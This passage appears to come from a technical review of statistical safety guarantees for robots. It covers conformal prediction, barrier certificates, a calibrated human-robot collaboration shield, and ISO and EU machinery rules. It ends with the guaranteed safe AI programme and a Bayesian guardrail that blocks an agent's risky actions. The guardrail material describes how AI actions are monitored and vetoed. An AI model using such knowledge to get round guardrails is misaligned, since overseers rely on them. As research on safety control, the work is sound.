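Some designs avoid the problem by intervening only once. The predictor of Jeong and colleagues decides at the start of an episode, before the robot has affected anything. Kim and colleagues ended each trial as soon as the shield intervened, so until then the arm moved exactly as it would have without it. A working robot would have to continue after the shield intervenes, with a tilted bottle in its hand, and the calibration data contain no such situations.

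Weighted conformal prediction corrects for changes in how often situations occur. It weights each calibration case by its density ratio, as importance sampling does. The developer must know these ratios, the calibration data must include every kind of situation that will occur, and the right action in a given situation must stay the same.

Adaptive versions adjust the threshold during use. For a 10% target error rate, the software can raise the threshold by 0.9 of a small step after each miss and lower it by 0.1 of a step after each success. These changes cancel out when one case in ten is a miss, so the long-run error rate approaches 10% even if the surroundings keep changing. The method doesn't require exchangeability, but someone has to tell the robot after every case whether the right action was in its set. The guarantee also applies only to the average over time, so errors can still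 cluster just after the robot arrives in a new home.

### Bounded errors and physical harm

None of these methods directly limits how often people get hurt. The table lists the error each one limits and how the robot responds when the score fails the test.

| Method | Error that calibration limits | Response |
|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | Losing the right action from the set | Ask a person |
| Singh and colleagues | Executing a movement that exceeds the force limit | Don't execute it |
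| Jeong and colleagues | Rewording an instruction when this lowers success | Keep the original wording |
| *FailureSpot* | Raising an alarm during a successful run | Raise an alarm |
| Kim and colleagues | Letting through a movement that causes a spill | Hold still |

An error in this sense can be harmless, such as choosing the blue cup instead of the white one, and a dangerous movement may not count as an error. Singh and colleagues set each force limit just above what was normal in expert demonstrations, with a minimum of 50 newtons. A single limit of 50 newtons would have classed 92% of the expert butter demonstrations as unsafe. Their limit for butter is 260 newtons, roughly the weight of a 26 kg object, and their method counts any force below that as safe, whatever the gripper is pressing against.

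Jeong and colleagues use "harm" to mean a lower chance of completing the task. When their system refuses to reword an instruction, the arm continues with the original instead of stopping, so it may still knock something over.

### Whether stopping is safe

Holding still was the right response for a bottle of rice but led to failure with the pan of wax. Kim and colleagues also built a simulated vehicle that had to leave a hot area before it overheated. Its camera could show burn damage only after the vehicle had left. The camera-only controller learned to stay in the hot area, where the vehicle overheated but the camera never showed damage. A calibrated threshold would not have helped, because the response to an alarm was itself dangerous.

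Stopping early can prevent a worse stop later. Lyu and colleagues had a UR5 arm reach towards the edge of its workspace, where its built-in safety system triggered a protective stop in all 20 trials. Adding a monitor that paused the arm when its internal state looked unusual reduced the protective stops to four, with the arm pausing in time in the other 16 trials. The monitor has no conformal guarantee, and the arm didn't finish the task with or without it. Pausing is a good outcome for an arm bolted to a table, but a humanoid that pauses halfway down a staircase could fall.

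*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a sequence of fallbacks for when no proposed movement passes the safety check. The robot first tries a safe stop, then backs up to its last acceptable position, then plans again, and finally asks a person to take over. Zhong, Liu and Wang recommend reporting how often a robot uses each fallback alongside its collision rate, since a robot can avoid collisions by stopping constantly.

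Robots that stop or ask when unsure are designed on the assumption that they can stop safely from every state in which they are allowed to operate. This assumes there are no loads missing from the robot's model, no blind spots and no soft obstacles, although all three are common in a home. Proving that a safe stop is always available would require analyzing how the robot moves, including how far a disturbance can push it while it brakes, and a threshold on a neural network's score does not provide that analysis.

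## Barrier certificates for systems with random disturbances

A barrier certificate analyzes the robot's motion, which a confidence threshold does not. It is a proof, based on a model of that motion, that random disturbances such as gusts of wind are unlikely to push the robot out of a set of safe states. The proof relies on a barrier function, which gives every state a score that is never negative and is at least 1 in unsafe states. If the score starts low and tends not to rise, the robot is unlikely to become unsafe.

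### From average change to a bound on failure

Let h(x) be the score of state x. A further condition limits how much the score may rise on average in one step, starting from any safe state x:

E[h(next state)] ≤ h(x) + λ

The number λ is the allowed drift. For a robot that starts in state x₀, the condition implies

probability of failure within k steps ≤ h(x₀) + kλ

*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) credits this bound to a 1967 book by Harold Kushner. If the starting score is 0.01 and the allowed drift is 10⁻⁶ per step, a robot that takes ten steps a second for an hour (36,000 steps) fails with probability at most 0.01 + 0.036, or 4.6%.

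The bound follows from Ville's inequality, which also underlies testing by betting. The robot's score plus a reserve of λ for each remaining step gives a total that starts at 0.046. At each step the score rises by at most λ on average and the reserve shrinks by λ, so the total does not rise on average. The total is never negative, and it reaches at least 1 if the robot fails. The robot's chance of failing is therefore at most 4.6%, just as a bettor who starts with 4.6 cents and plays at fair or unfavourable odds has at most a 4.6% chance of ever reaching a dollar.

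A small drone in a corridor gives exactly these numbers. The walls are one metre from the centre line, and the drone starts ten centimetres off it. At each step it halves its distance from the centre, and a gust then moves it sideways by a random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one millimetre. Let the score be the squared distance from the centre in metres, which is 1 at the walls and 0.01 at the start. If the drone is at x, its expected score after one step is

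x²/4 + 10⁻⁶

This is never more than x² + 10⁻⁶, so the allowed drift is 10⁻⁶.

The calculation gives 4.6%, even though the drone usually stays within a few millimetres of the centre line, because it uses only the average and standard deviation of the gusts. Rare, large gusts can have the same average and standard deviation as frequent, small ones. Suppose the air is still except for a one-metre gust once in a million steps, equally likely in either direction. The standard deviation is again one millimetre, but the drone has a 3.5% chance of hitting a wall within the hour even if it starts at the centre.

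If the gusts follow a normal distribution, such outliers are practically impossible, and using the fourth power of the distance as the score instead of the square gives a tighter bound. The starting score is then 10⁻⁴ and the allowed drift is only 3.6×10⁻¹², which gives a bound of about 0.01% for the hour. Two drones whose gusts have the same standard deviation can therefore have very different risks. They are hard to distinguish using data, because a 10,000-step recording of the drone with outliers has a 99% chance of containing no one-metre gust.

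### How small risks add up

Some methods guarantee a minimum probability of staying safe for only one step at a time. If the guarantee holds from every safe state, a developer can multiply the one-step probabilities to get a guarantee over many steps, but the guaranteed probability falls quickly as the number of steps grows.

| Guaranteed safety per step | After one second (10 steps) | After one minute | After one hour |
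|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 0.2% | Practically zero |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 94.2% | 2.7% |
| 99.9999% | 99.999% | 99.94% | 96.5% |

If a 95% safety guarantee over an hour is calculated by multiplying per-step safety probabilities, the failure probability at each step has to be below about 1.4 in a million. This calculation may greatly overestimate the true risk, because it assumes the robot is in its most dangerous safe state at every step.

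The barrier bound also weakens with time, reaching 100% after 27.5 hours in the drone example. It would stay at the starting score forever if the allowed drift were zero. The drift can't be zero here because wind can only push a drone at the centre of the corridor away from the centre, so its squared distance from the centre must rise on average.

### Certifying one step of an unknown system

Developers rarely know the distribution of the disturbances. Taoran Wu, Bai Xue and colleagues have worked on learning certificates from samples instead.

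Its first approach assumes the least. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, know neither how the system moves nor what disturbs it. They have only recorded transitions, each consisting of a state and the state one step later. With confidence 1 − δ, their theorem guarantees that from at least a share 1 − α₁ of the safe states, the system remains safe for one step with probability at least 1 − α₂. If the certificate has m adjustable coefficients, the basic method needs

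N ≥ 2/(α₁α₂) × (ln(1/δ) + m + 1)

transitions. In the tests, α₁ and α₂ were 5% and δ was one in a million. That required 15,053 transitions for systems with two state variables and 114,253 for one with seven. The method found certificates for five of nine simulated systems.

This version uses more data than necessary. Its score is a fixed negative number in unsafe states and a polynomial that is never negative in safe ones. The score after each sampled step must be at least a set fraction of the score before it. A polynomial that is zero everywhere meets this condition if no sampled transition leaves the safe set, but no polynomial can meet it if any transition leaves. The method therefore accepts a system exactly when the sample contains no failures, and the zero-failure formula would give the same guarantee from 5,520 transitions, whatever the number of state variables.

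Another version uses a score with an allowed drift, as in the drone example, and gives a separate bound for each state. It returned bounds for all nine systems, and for the first it guaranteed about 99% safety for one step. It needed 5 to 21 million transitions per system.

Wu and colleagues also prove a theorem that allows neural networks as certificates. The number of sampled transitions it requires depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a family of functions can fit. For the simplest polynomials in the tests, the theorem would require about 127,000 transitions instead of 15,053. For a network with a VC dimension of 10,000, it would require about 194 million.

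A one-step guarantee of 95% falls below 50% after 14 steps, or 1.4 seconds at ten steps a second. Even this assumes that the robot never enters the 5% of the safe set that the guarantee may leave out. The robot could spend most of its time there, because the 5% doesn't measure how often it visits those states. The group suggests reapplying the guarantee at each step during operation, but this does not limit the risk over the whole hour.

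### Several steps with known motion

The group's finite-time method assumes that the developer has an exact formula for how the system moves and lacks only the distribution of the disturbances. The developer can therefore check one sampled gust against every state at once, by using the formula to calculate where it would take the system from each state.

The score now works the other way round: it is positive in the region to be certified and zero or negative in unsafe states. For every sampled disturbance and every safe state, the next score must be at least a fixed fraction of the present one, such as 99%. A positive score then stays positive, so none of the sampled disturbances can push the system out of the region. With confidence 1 − δ, the theorem guarantees that a system starting in the region stays there for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ, provided that the number of sampled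 disturbances is at least

M = 2/ε × (ln(1/δ) + m)

In one test with two state variables, the researchers used ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, which requires about 4,400 samples. They obtained a 95% safety guarantee over five steps for a region covering 65% of the safe set. A proof against every possible disturbance covered 45% of the safe set.

If the certificate had been fixed beforehand, 688 samples would have been enough. The method needs more because it chooses the certificate to fit the same data that test it, and a flexible function can fit a sample by chance. Wu and colleagues argue that several earlier papers do not properly justify this step. Fitting the certificate to one sample and testing it on 688 fresh disturbances could save data. This would also work for a neural-network certificate, since its VC dimension would no longer matter, but the test would still have to verify the certificate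 for each fresh disturbance at every state in the region.

The probabilities of staying safe at each step are still multiplied together, so the guarantee weakens as the number of steps grows. Reaching 95% over 36,000 steps with the same type of polynomial would take about 31 million samples. Each sample adds a constraint to the optimisation, which already took almost eight minutes with 4,400 samples.

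For some systems, the method cannot certify any region as safe. In a simplified jet engine model, it failed even when the permitted failure rate per step was 99%. A score with an allowed drift did give a bound, but the drift was 0.038 per step even with the disturbance distribution known, so the bound becomes useless within 27 steps.

### Guarantees without a time limit

A guarantee can avoid this decay when disturbances are bounded. Suppose no gust can move the drone more than five centimetres. If the drone is within ten centimetres of the centre, halving the distance brings it within five, and the next gust takes it back to ten at most, so it can never leave this zone. Such a zone is a robust invariant set, a set of states that no possible disturbance can push the system out of.

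In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) prove that a system has some chance of staying safe forever only if its safe states contain a robust invariant set. The drone has no such set if gusts are normally distributed, because a gust of any size is possible. It is therefore certain to hit a wall eventually, though probably only after an extremely long time.

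The method first calculates a robust invariant set from the formula for the system's motion and the range of possible disturbances, which it assumes to be known. It then uses samples to certify that the system will probably reach this set without becoming unsafe on the way. This second step relies on a score that must grow by a fixed factor at every time step until the system arrives. The score has a maximum, so this growth cannot continue for long. For example, a score that starts at a quarter of its maximum and grows by 10% per time step would pass the maximum at the fifteenth, so the system must have arrived by then.

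If a system takes at most K steps to reach a safe region, and each step may go wrong with probability ε, the system stays safe forever with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. For ε = 3% and K = 15, this is about 63%. The bound stops decreasing once the system reaches the region, because no disturbance in the assumed range can push it out again.

The group tested the method on nine simulated systems with two to six state variables, at 99.9% confidence. Each certificate required 1,194 to 2,394 sampled disturbances, plus an equal number for a preparatory calculation. The table shows the share of the safe set that the method certified for five of the systems.

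| Simulated system | State variables | Safe forever under every disturbance | At least 80% likely to stay safe forever | At least 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial example | 2 | 10% | 43% | 74% |
| Jet engine | 2 | 65% | 89% | 90% |
| Spinning rotor | 3 | 79% | 96% | 98% |
| Light in an optical cavity | 4 | 65% | 97% | 99% |
| Artificial example | 6 | 7% | 19% | 73% |

For one starting point in the first system, the new method guarantees at least a 94% probability of staying safe forever. For the same point, the finite-time bound on the probability of staying safe falls below 5% after 100 steps.

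The researchers also tested the guarantee in a simulated predator-prey model. The certificate's condition was supposed to hold in at least 97% of single steps, and it held in more than 99.6% from every state they sampled. Over runs of 1,000 steps, the system stayed safe more often than the certificate guaranteed. These results support the mathematics, but they are not evidence about a physical machine, because the simulation used the same formula and disturbance distribution as the proof.

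With ε = 3%, no state outside the invariant set can receive a guarantee above 97%. Lowering the permitted failure probability to 10⁻⁴ would take about 458,000 samples for the first system, even for states only one step away from the invariant set.

The assumed range of disturbances is the more serious limitation, because samples cannot establish it. If 2,394 recorded gusts all move the drone by less than five centimetres, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that larger gusts occur less than once in about 800 steps. At ten steps a second, that allows one about every 80 seconds. A guarantee with no time limit needs a physical reason why larger disturbances are impossible.

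### From test systems to robots

None of the three papers reports a test on a physical machine, although the one-step paper includes a case study in the driving simulator CARLA. The largest numerical test system has seven state variables. A robot arm with seven joints has at least 14, and a general fourth-degree polynomial in 14 variables has 3,060 coefficients. At ε = 3%, the infinite-time method would need about 204,500 samples for a polynomial of that size. It needed 1,528 for the two-variable example, which took about four minutes to compute.

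These polynomials would be far too large to use with camera images. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and even a second-degree polynomial in that many variables has about 11 billion coefficients. The finite-time and infinite-time methods would also need an exact formula for the next image.

Such a formula is hard to obtain even for the robot's own movements. A developer could treat the difference between predicted and actual motion as part of the disturbance, but the theorems assume that disturbances are independent and have the same distribution in every state. A worn gripper or a bent propeller violates both assumptions, because the errors it causes persist from one step to the next and depend on what the robot is doing.

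### Certifying a safety layer instead

A barrier certificate can cover a simple safety layer between the learned policy and the motors, rather than the whole policy. Before each step, the layer calculates the expected score after the proposed command. If it would rise by no more than the allowed drift, the robot executes the command. Otherwise, the layer substitutes a command that meets this condition. The bound then holds whatever the policy proposes, even if the policy is a large neural network that works from camera images. In the drone example, the layer needs only the distance from the centre line.

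This is a strong answer to the problem of dimension, but the layer restricts what the robot can do. With the squared distance as the score and a drift of 10⁻⁶, the drone may never aim for a point farther from the centre than its present position. A more permissive score could be zero in the middle half of the corridor and rise to 1 at the walls:

h(x) = ((|x| − 0.5) / 0.5)² if |x| is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise

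The policy may then aim for any point within 50 centimetres of the centre. The allowed drift rises to 4×10⁻⁶, and the bound on the probability of hitting a wall within an hour rises from 4.6% to 14.4%. The complaint by He and colleagues that such methods are too conservative therefore still applies, although better knowledge of the gusts would lower both bounds.

The layer also needs an estimate of the robot's position. If the drone estimates its position with a camera, fog may shift the estimate in the same direction for minutes, and the calculation for independent gusts does not cover this error. A separate distance sensor would make the layer less dependent on the camera, but that sensor's failures would need a bound too.

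A low-dimensional safety layer protects only against hazards that its variables describe. Distance and speed are enough to keep a drone away from a wall, and set-based shields apply a similar idea to robot arms near people. Stopping a household robot from putting a metal bowl in the microwave would also require detecting that the bowl is metal, which depends on the learned perception that the certificate was meant to leave out.

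## A robot arm that shares its workspace with a person

A safety layer for a robot arm that works beside a person depends on learned perception, because it must locate the person's hands and estimate where they could be a moment later. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, April 2026) uses conformal prediction to calibrate forecasts of the person's movements. A shield uses these forecasts to let the arm move only if the arm can stop before the person could reach it. A revised version of the paper adds an estimate of dangerous failures per hour, the unit that machinery standards use.

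### From camera images to a permitted movement

The system tracks 13 joints of the person's body. A neural network marks each joint in the images from two cameras and estimates how uncertain each mark is. The system then triangulates the marks to get each joint's position in space and the uncertainty of that position. A second network uses the last 50 poses (two seconds) to predict the next ten (0.4 seconds).

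To calibrate the forecasts, Thumm and colleagues compare them with the recorded positions of the joints. The score for each prediction is its error divided by σ, the predicted standard deviation in the direction where the network is least certain. Conformal prediction turns these scores into a threshold α. The set that should contain the joint is then a sphere around its predicted position, with

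radius = α × σ

For example, if α is 8 and σ is 3 cm, the radius is 24 cm. The sphere grows as the network's uncertainty increases. Because the score uses the final prediction, α accounts for errors in both locating the joint and forecasting its movement.

The spheres apply at the ten predicted moments, which are 40 milliseconds apart. Between these moments, the software expands the latest sphere at 2 m/s, a speed taken from ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards around machines. This adds at most 8 cm. The software then encloses the spheres of neighbouring joints in a capsule that also allows for the thickness of the limb.

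The shield, called SARA, runs a check every four milliseconds. It calculates the space the arm would sweep if it took one more short step and then braked to a stop, and compares this with the space the person could occupy in the same time. If the two do not overlap, the arm takes the step. Otherwise it brakes along the path that passed the previous check. The arm therefore always has a verified stop available, but the verification is valid only if the capsules around the person cover all the space the person could occupy.

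### How 130 chances of error add up

Thirteen joints at ten moments make 130 spheres, and an error in any of them could make the shield respond incorrectly. If each sphere missed its joint 1% of the time and the misses were independent, 73% of predictions would contain at least one miss. Real misses are correlated, because a wrist that is outside its sphere at one moment is probably outside the next one too, but nobody knows in advance how strongly.

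The union bound works without that knowledge. It is the rule that the probability of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities. To keep the total below 1%, each sphere is therefore allowed an error rate of 1%/130, or about 0.008%. Conformal calibration at that level requires at least 12,999 cases.

Thumm and colleagues calibrated each of the 130 thresholds at 99.99%, so the union bound on the total error is 1.3%. In the test, joints were outside their spheres 0.016% of the time instead of 0.01%. Coverage also fell short in the first version of the paper, at 98.25% for a target of 99%, which Thumm and colleagues attributed to faster movements in the test data. At the measured miss rate of 0.016%, the union bound rises to 2.1%. But misses tended to occur together, so the probability that a prediction contained any miss was at most 1.3%, even allowing for sampling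 error.

A developer can take the largest score in each calibration case, as with the worst step of a navigation route, and use these scores to set one threshold for all the spheres. The permitted error then doesn't have to be divided by 130, and in principle 99 cases are enough for a total error of 1%. However, the joint with the least reliable uncertainty estimate makes every sphere larger.

Both methods require the calibration cases to be exchangeable with those the robot meets in use. Thumm and colleagues calibrated on half of one person's recordings, and consecutive cases share 49 of their 50 input poses, so thousands of cases may contain little more information than a few dozen separate movements.

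### Smaller spheres and lost working time

The recordings come from Human3.6M, a collection of human movements filmed in a laboratory. Thumm and colleagues trained the networks on five people, used a sixth person for validation and calibration, and tested on a seventh. The table compares four ways of setting the spheres. Its radii are converted from the volumes in the paper.

| Method | Joints outside their sphere | Median radius | 95th-percentile radius |
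|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed from ISO 13855 | 0.0005% | 55 cm | 92 cm |
| One calibrated threshold | 0.0001% | 46 cm | 115 cm |
| 130 calibrated thresholds | 0.016% | 28 cm | 54 cm |
| The networks' own uncertainty, uncalibrated | 0.68% | 14 cm | 35 cm |

The ISO method assumes that a joint may move at 2 m/s in any direction. Replacing it with the 130 thresholds reduces the median volume by a factor of 7.6, which halves the radius. The arm could then keep working with a person about 27 cm closer, though the paper does not measure how many more tasks the arm would complete in an hour.

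The paper reports how often the system lacks a usable prediction. Detectors reject images and movements unlike the training data, and they are set to also reject about 10% of familiar inputs. The forecast needs 50 poses in a row, so a single rejected image could block it for two seconds. If 5% of images were rejected, independently of one another, 92.3% of forecasts would be blocked.

Thumm and colleagues therefore replace a rejected pose with the one predicted earlier, and accept new forecasts again after three good images. This raised the share of time steps with a valid forecast from 68.7% to 74.7%. In the remaining quarter of time steps, the arm must rely on an older forecast, which runs out after 0.4 seconds. The coverage guarantee does not apply to reused predictions.

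The system also ran on a Franka arm with an Intel RealSense depth camera. In every test, the arm stopped before the person could reach it, but the paper does not give the number of tests. The depth camera replaced the two ordinary cameras used in the recordings, so the measured error rates do not apply to this hardware.

Processing one prediction took a median of 66 milliseconds on a powerful desktop computer, but a new image arrives every 40 milliseconds. Checking for unfamiliar inputs took more than two thirds of the processing time. A hand moving at 2 m/s travels 13 cm in 66 milliseconds. Thumm and colleagues leave guarantees on processing time to future work.

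### From wrong predictions to dangerous failures per hour

ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades these parts by their average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Performance level d, the second strictest of five, allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ per hour. The upper limit corresponds to one dangerous failure in 114 years of continuous operation.

A per-prediction coverage of 99% is nowhere near this. At 25 predictions a second, a robot makes 90,000 an hour, of which 900 would be wrong. That is 900 million times the upper limit for level d. But most wrong predictions are harmless, because the person is too far from the arm or the error is on the side facing away from it. Thumm and colleagues account for this by calculating

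dangerous failures per hour = checks per hour × P(wrong prediction) × P(contact, given a wrong prediction)

The shield makes 900,000 checks an hour, and the probability of a wrong prediction is at most 1.3%. A simulation replayed the wrong predictions at 265 billion random positions around an arm that was moving objects. Four of these placements led to a dangerous contact, which gives an upper bound of about 8.1×10⁻¹¹ on the probability that a wrong prediction leads to one. Multiplying the three numbers gives at most 9.5×10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, at 99.999% confidence.

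This is just inside level d. The ISO speed assumption gave a bound of 1.6×10⁻⁷ and the single threshold gave 1.9×10⁻⁸, so the smaller spheres came with a higher permitted failure rate. Without calibration, the bound was 0.016 per hour, or one dangerous failure every 62 hours.

Part of the 9.5×10⁻⁷ comes from the very high confidence level. Using the observed share of four in 265 billion instead of its upper bound would give 1.8×10⁻⁷, and more simulation could bring the bound closer to that figure.

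Other parts of the calculation also make the system look safer. The simulated person is in the arm's path for only 2.3 minutes in each hour. If dangerous contacts increase in proportion to that time, increasing the time by slightly more than 5% would push the bound above the limit for level d. A worker who hands parts to the arm all day would be exposed for far longer.

The 265 billion placements also reuse only 434 wrong predictions, all from recordings of one person. Each prediction was placed about 610 million times, so we learn a great deal about those errors but nothing about errors that other people's movements would cause. Running 299 trials in one kitchen has the same problem.

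Thumm and colleagues also removed test data in which a body part moved faster than 2 m/s, because the ISO method assumes that this never happens. A person who stumbles or grabs at a falling workpiece may well exceed that speed. Thumm and colleagues list a larger and more varied set of movements as future work.

### Rates made for hardware faults

Engineers normally calculate the failure rate for ISO 13849 from the reliability of components, such as a relay whose contacts can weld together. These components fail at unpredictable times, and mostly in one machine at a time. A neural network that fails to detect a person's arm in a reflective sleeve may fail every time, in every factory that uses the software, even when all the hardware works. The standard treats software errors as systematic faults, which developers have to prevent through careful specification, programming and testing.

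Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that a low failure rate alone is not enough for a performance level. ISO 13849 also requires a suitable control architecture, fault diagnosis and protection against common-cause failures. Their system has a single channel, so it cannot meet Category 3, under which no single fault may disable the safety function. A second vision channel would help only to the extent that the two do not make the same mistakes, and this is hard to establish, as it was for Mobileye's redundant sensing.

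When every component has to work, their failure rates add up. If vision accounts for 9.5×10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the cameras, computer, motor control and brakes together can add only 5×10⁻⁸ before the total exceeds the limit for level d. A developer would therefore have to reduce the vision system's rate well below its present bound, even if every assumption behind that bound were correct.

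ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, also uses performance levels. Its 2011 edition generally required level d with Category 3 for safety-related controls. ISO (2025) published a third edition of the first part in February 2025, and the European version, CEN's *EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), replaces the 2011 text. The revised second part covers robot applications. According to Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 humanoid safety standards*, it incorporates the force and pressure limits of an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, and refers to "collaborative applications" instead of collaborative robots. This wording makes sense because attaching a tool such as a knife can make a harmless arm dangerous.

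Those limits are an alternative to keeping the arm and the person apart. The arm may touch someone if the contact is gentle enough, such as pressing on a trapped hand with no more than 140 newtons. A robot may also move no faster than 250 mm/s when a person guides it manually at reduced speed. Neither limit requires a forecast of where the person will be, so slow, gentle movement is a useful second defence if a prediction is wrong. But it makes the robot less productive and does not make a sharp or hot tool safe.

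### Learned safety functions in European law

The EU's Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) will replace the current Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Its strictest category includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It also includes machines with such systems built in, but the stricter rules apply only to those systems, not to the rest of the machine. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body, not just the manufacturer, must assess everything in this category.

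It is unclear whether the arm's vision system would fall into the strict category. Its networks learn during development and do not change afterwards, and the Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, points out that most machine-learning models in use are frozen in this way. If the strict category does not cover frozen models, the vision system would probably still belong to a second category, for devices that detect the presence of people. Manufacturers can assess products in that category themselves if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

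The Regulation sets no maximum failure rate. It requires that errors in the control logic do not lead to hazardous situations, which, taken literally, would rule out any system with a known error rate. But it accepts that some objectives may be unattainable given the state of the art, in which case the manufacturer must come as close to them as possible. Numerical failure rates appear in the standards that manufacturers use to show compliance, such as ISO 13849.

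Some of the Regulation's requirements would also produce evidence for a probabilistic guarantee. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space. Their software-based safety systems must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year. These records could show how often predictions are wrong around real workers, although under the Regulation they can be used only to demonstrate compliance to the authorities.

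Under an amendment the European Union adopted in July 2026, most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of what the new requirements will cover. Until they apply, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act, and the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply in full.

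### Robots that fall when the power is cut

An arm bolted to a table can stop, engage its brakes and switch off its motors without falling, but a humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone nearby. An IEEE study group on humanoids reported in 2025 that most existing robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable without active control.

BSI, the British standards body, notes that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and that ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply to industrial settings. ISO is therefore developing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels. ISO lists it as a committee draft, which national bodies review before a public draft. Novanta, a company that takes part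 in the work, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. That would put publication in mid-2028, about a year and a half after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply.

Under the European Union's Regulation, a machine must cut the energy supply to the motors concerned after a normal stop. If there are operational reasons to keep the power on, it must monitor and maintain the stopped condition. An emergency stop may trigger protective movements where necessary, which could allow a humanoid to kneel before its motors switch off. A power interruption must also not lead to a hazardous situation, so a humanoid would need reserve power or a way to collapse without hurting anyone.

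Keeping the power on makes balance control part of the safety function, so its dangerous failures add to those of the vision system, the computer and the motors. A shield like SARA would also need a different check, to verify that braking ends in a posture the robot can hold without power. Until the robot reached that posture, the space to keep clear would include everywhere it might fall.

The new standard covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will not settle these questions for homes. A separate ISO project, described in DPS's *ISO/WD 25874*, is meant to set safety requirements common to industrial and service robots, but it was still a working draft in January 2026. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances that fall under EU rules for electrical or radio equipment, so whether it applies to a household humanoid such as NEO may depend on whether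 the robot counts as a household appliance.

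## Guaranteed safe AI and the dispute over physical-world proofs

ISO 13849 and similar standards deal with one safety function of one machine at a time. A group of AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, wants guarantees that cover every safety-relevant effect of an AI system. They call this programme guaranteed safe AI and describe it in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). They worry most about AI more intelligent than people, but their examples include self-driving cars and household robots.

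### A world model, a safety specification and a verifier

Guaranteed safe AI combines three components. A world model describes mathematically what would happen after each possible output of the AI. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. For a kitchen robot, the specification might limit the force on a person's hand, and the verifier would calculate how likely a planned movement is to exceed that limit.

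Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to check. They consider only levels 8 to 10 strong. Level 9 is a proven upper bound on the probability of failure, and it includes proofs that this probability is zero in the world model.

They argue against relying on tests alone because conditions may change afterwards. If a car drives a million miles without help from its test driver, they say, it probably fails less than once in a million miles. The zero-failure formula gives 63% confidence in that claim. But the result would no longer apply if human drivers became more aggressive as they got used to automated cars. A world model could include this change before it happened, which a record of past driving cannot do.

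They also cite the safety record of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence that models make structures safer, but weaker evidence for proofs, because the 0.4% comes from counting collapsed bridges.

The robot examples are only sketches. The self-driving car has a ranked set of rules. Monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and when they don't, a backup system follows a smaller set of core rules. The household robot must do chores and ensure that no harm comes to people, and its world model covers different homes and the robot's own constraints. The example does not define harm or explain how to model the homes, which would be the hardest parts.

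Human behaviour is also hard to model, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and verifying the system against each one. Mobileye's driving rules take a similar approach. In both cases, covering more behaviours leaves the system less freedom to move.

### Blocking actions by a cautious estimate of harm

Developers rarely know which world model is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a guardrail that considers many models, which it calls theories. Each theory starts with a prior probability, and Bayes' theorem updates it with every observation. Before each action, the guardrail looks at the theories that are still plausible and finds the one that predicts the most harm. If the predicted harm is above a set limit, the guardrail blocks the action.

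Suppose a household robot is about to put a bowl in the microwave, and its theories are as follows.

| Theory | Current probability | Chance of a fire |
|---|---|---|
| The bowl is ceramic | 95% | 0% |
| The bowl is painted metal | 4% | 50% |
| The bowl is ceramic with a metal rim | 1% | 20% |

The average chance of a fire is 2.2%, so a guardrail with a 5% limit that used the average would allow the action. The cautious guardrail goes through the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the running total of probabilities, counting that theory. With α = 2%, painted metal stays on the list, because 4% is more than 2% of the running total of 99%, but the metal rim drops out. The highest remaining prediction is 50%, so the guardrail blocks the action. With α = 5%, painted metal drops out too, and the estimate falls from 50% to zero.

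The choice of α is therefore critical, and the theorem ties it to the prior. If

α < δ × prior probability of the true theory

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the cautious estimate, whatever the action and however long the robot operates.

The proof uses the same principle as testing by betting. If the data come from the true theory, then one divided by that theory's current probability does not rise on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this quantity ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability stays above δ times its prior, and therefore above α. Since the running total is never more than 1, the true theory stays on the list. The cautious estimate is the highest prediction on that list, so it is at least as high as the true theory's prediction.

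This theorem allows observations to depend on each other and on the robot's own actions. That is an advantage over standard conformal prediction, which loses its guarantee when a robot's actions change the situations it encounters.

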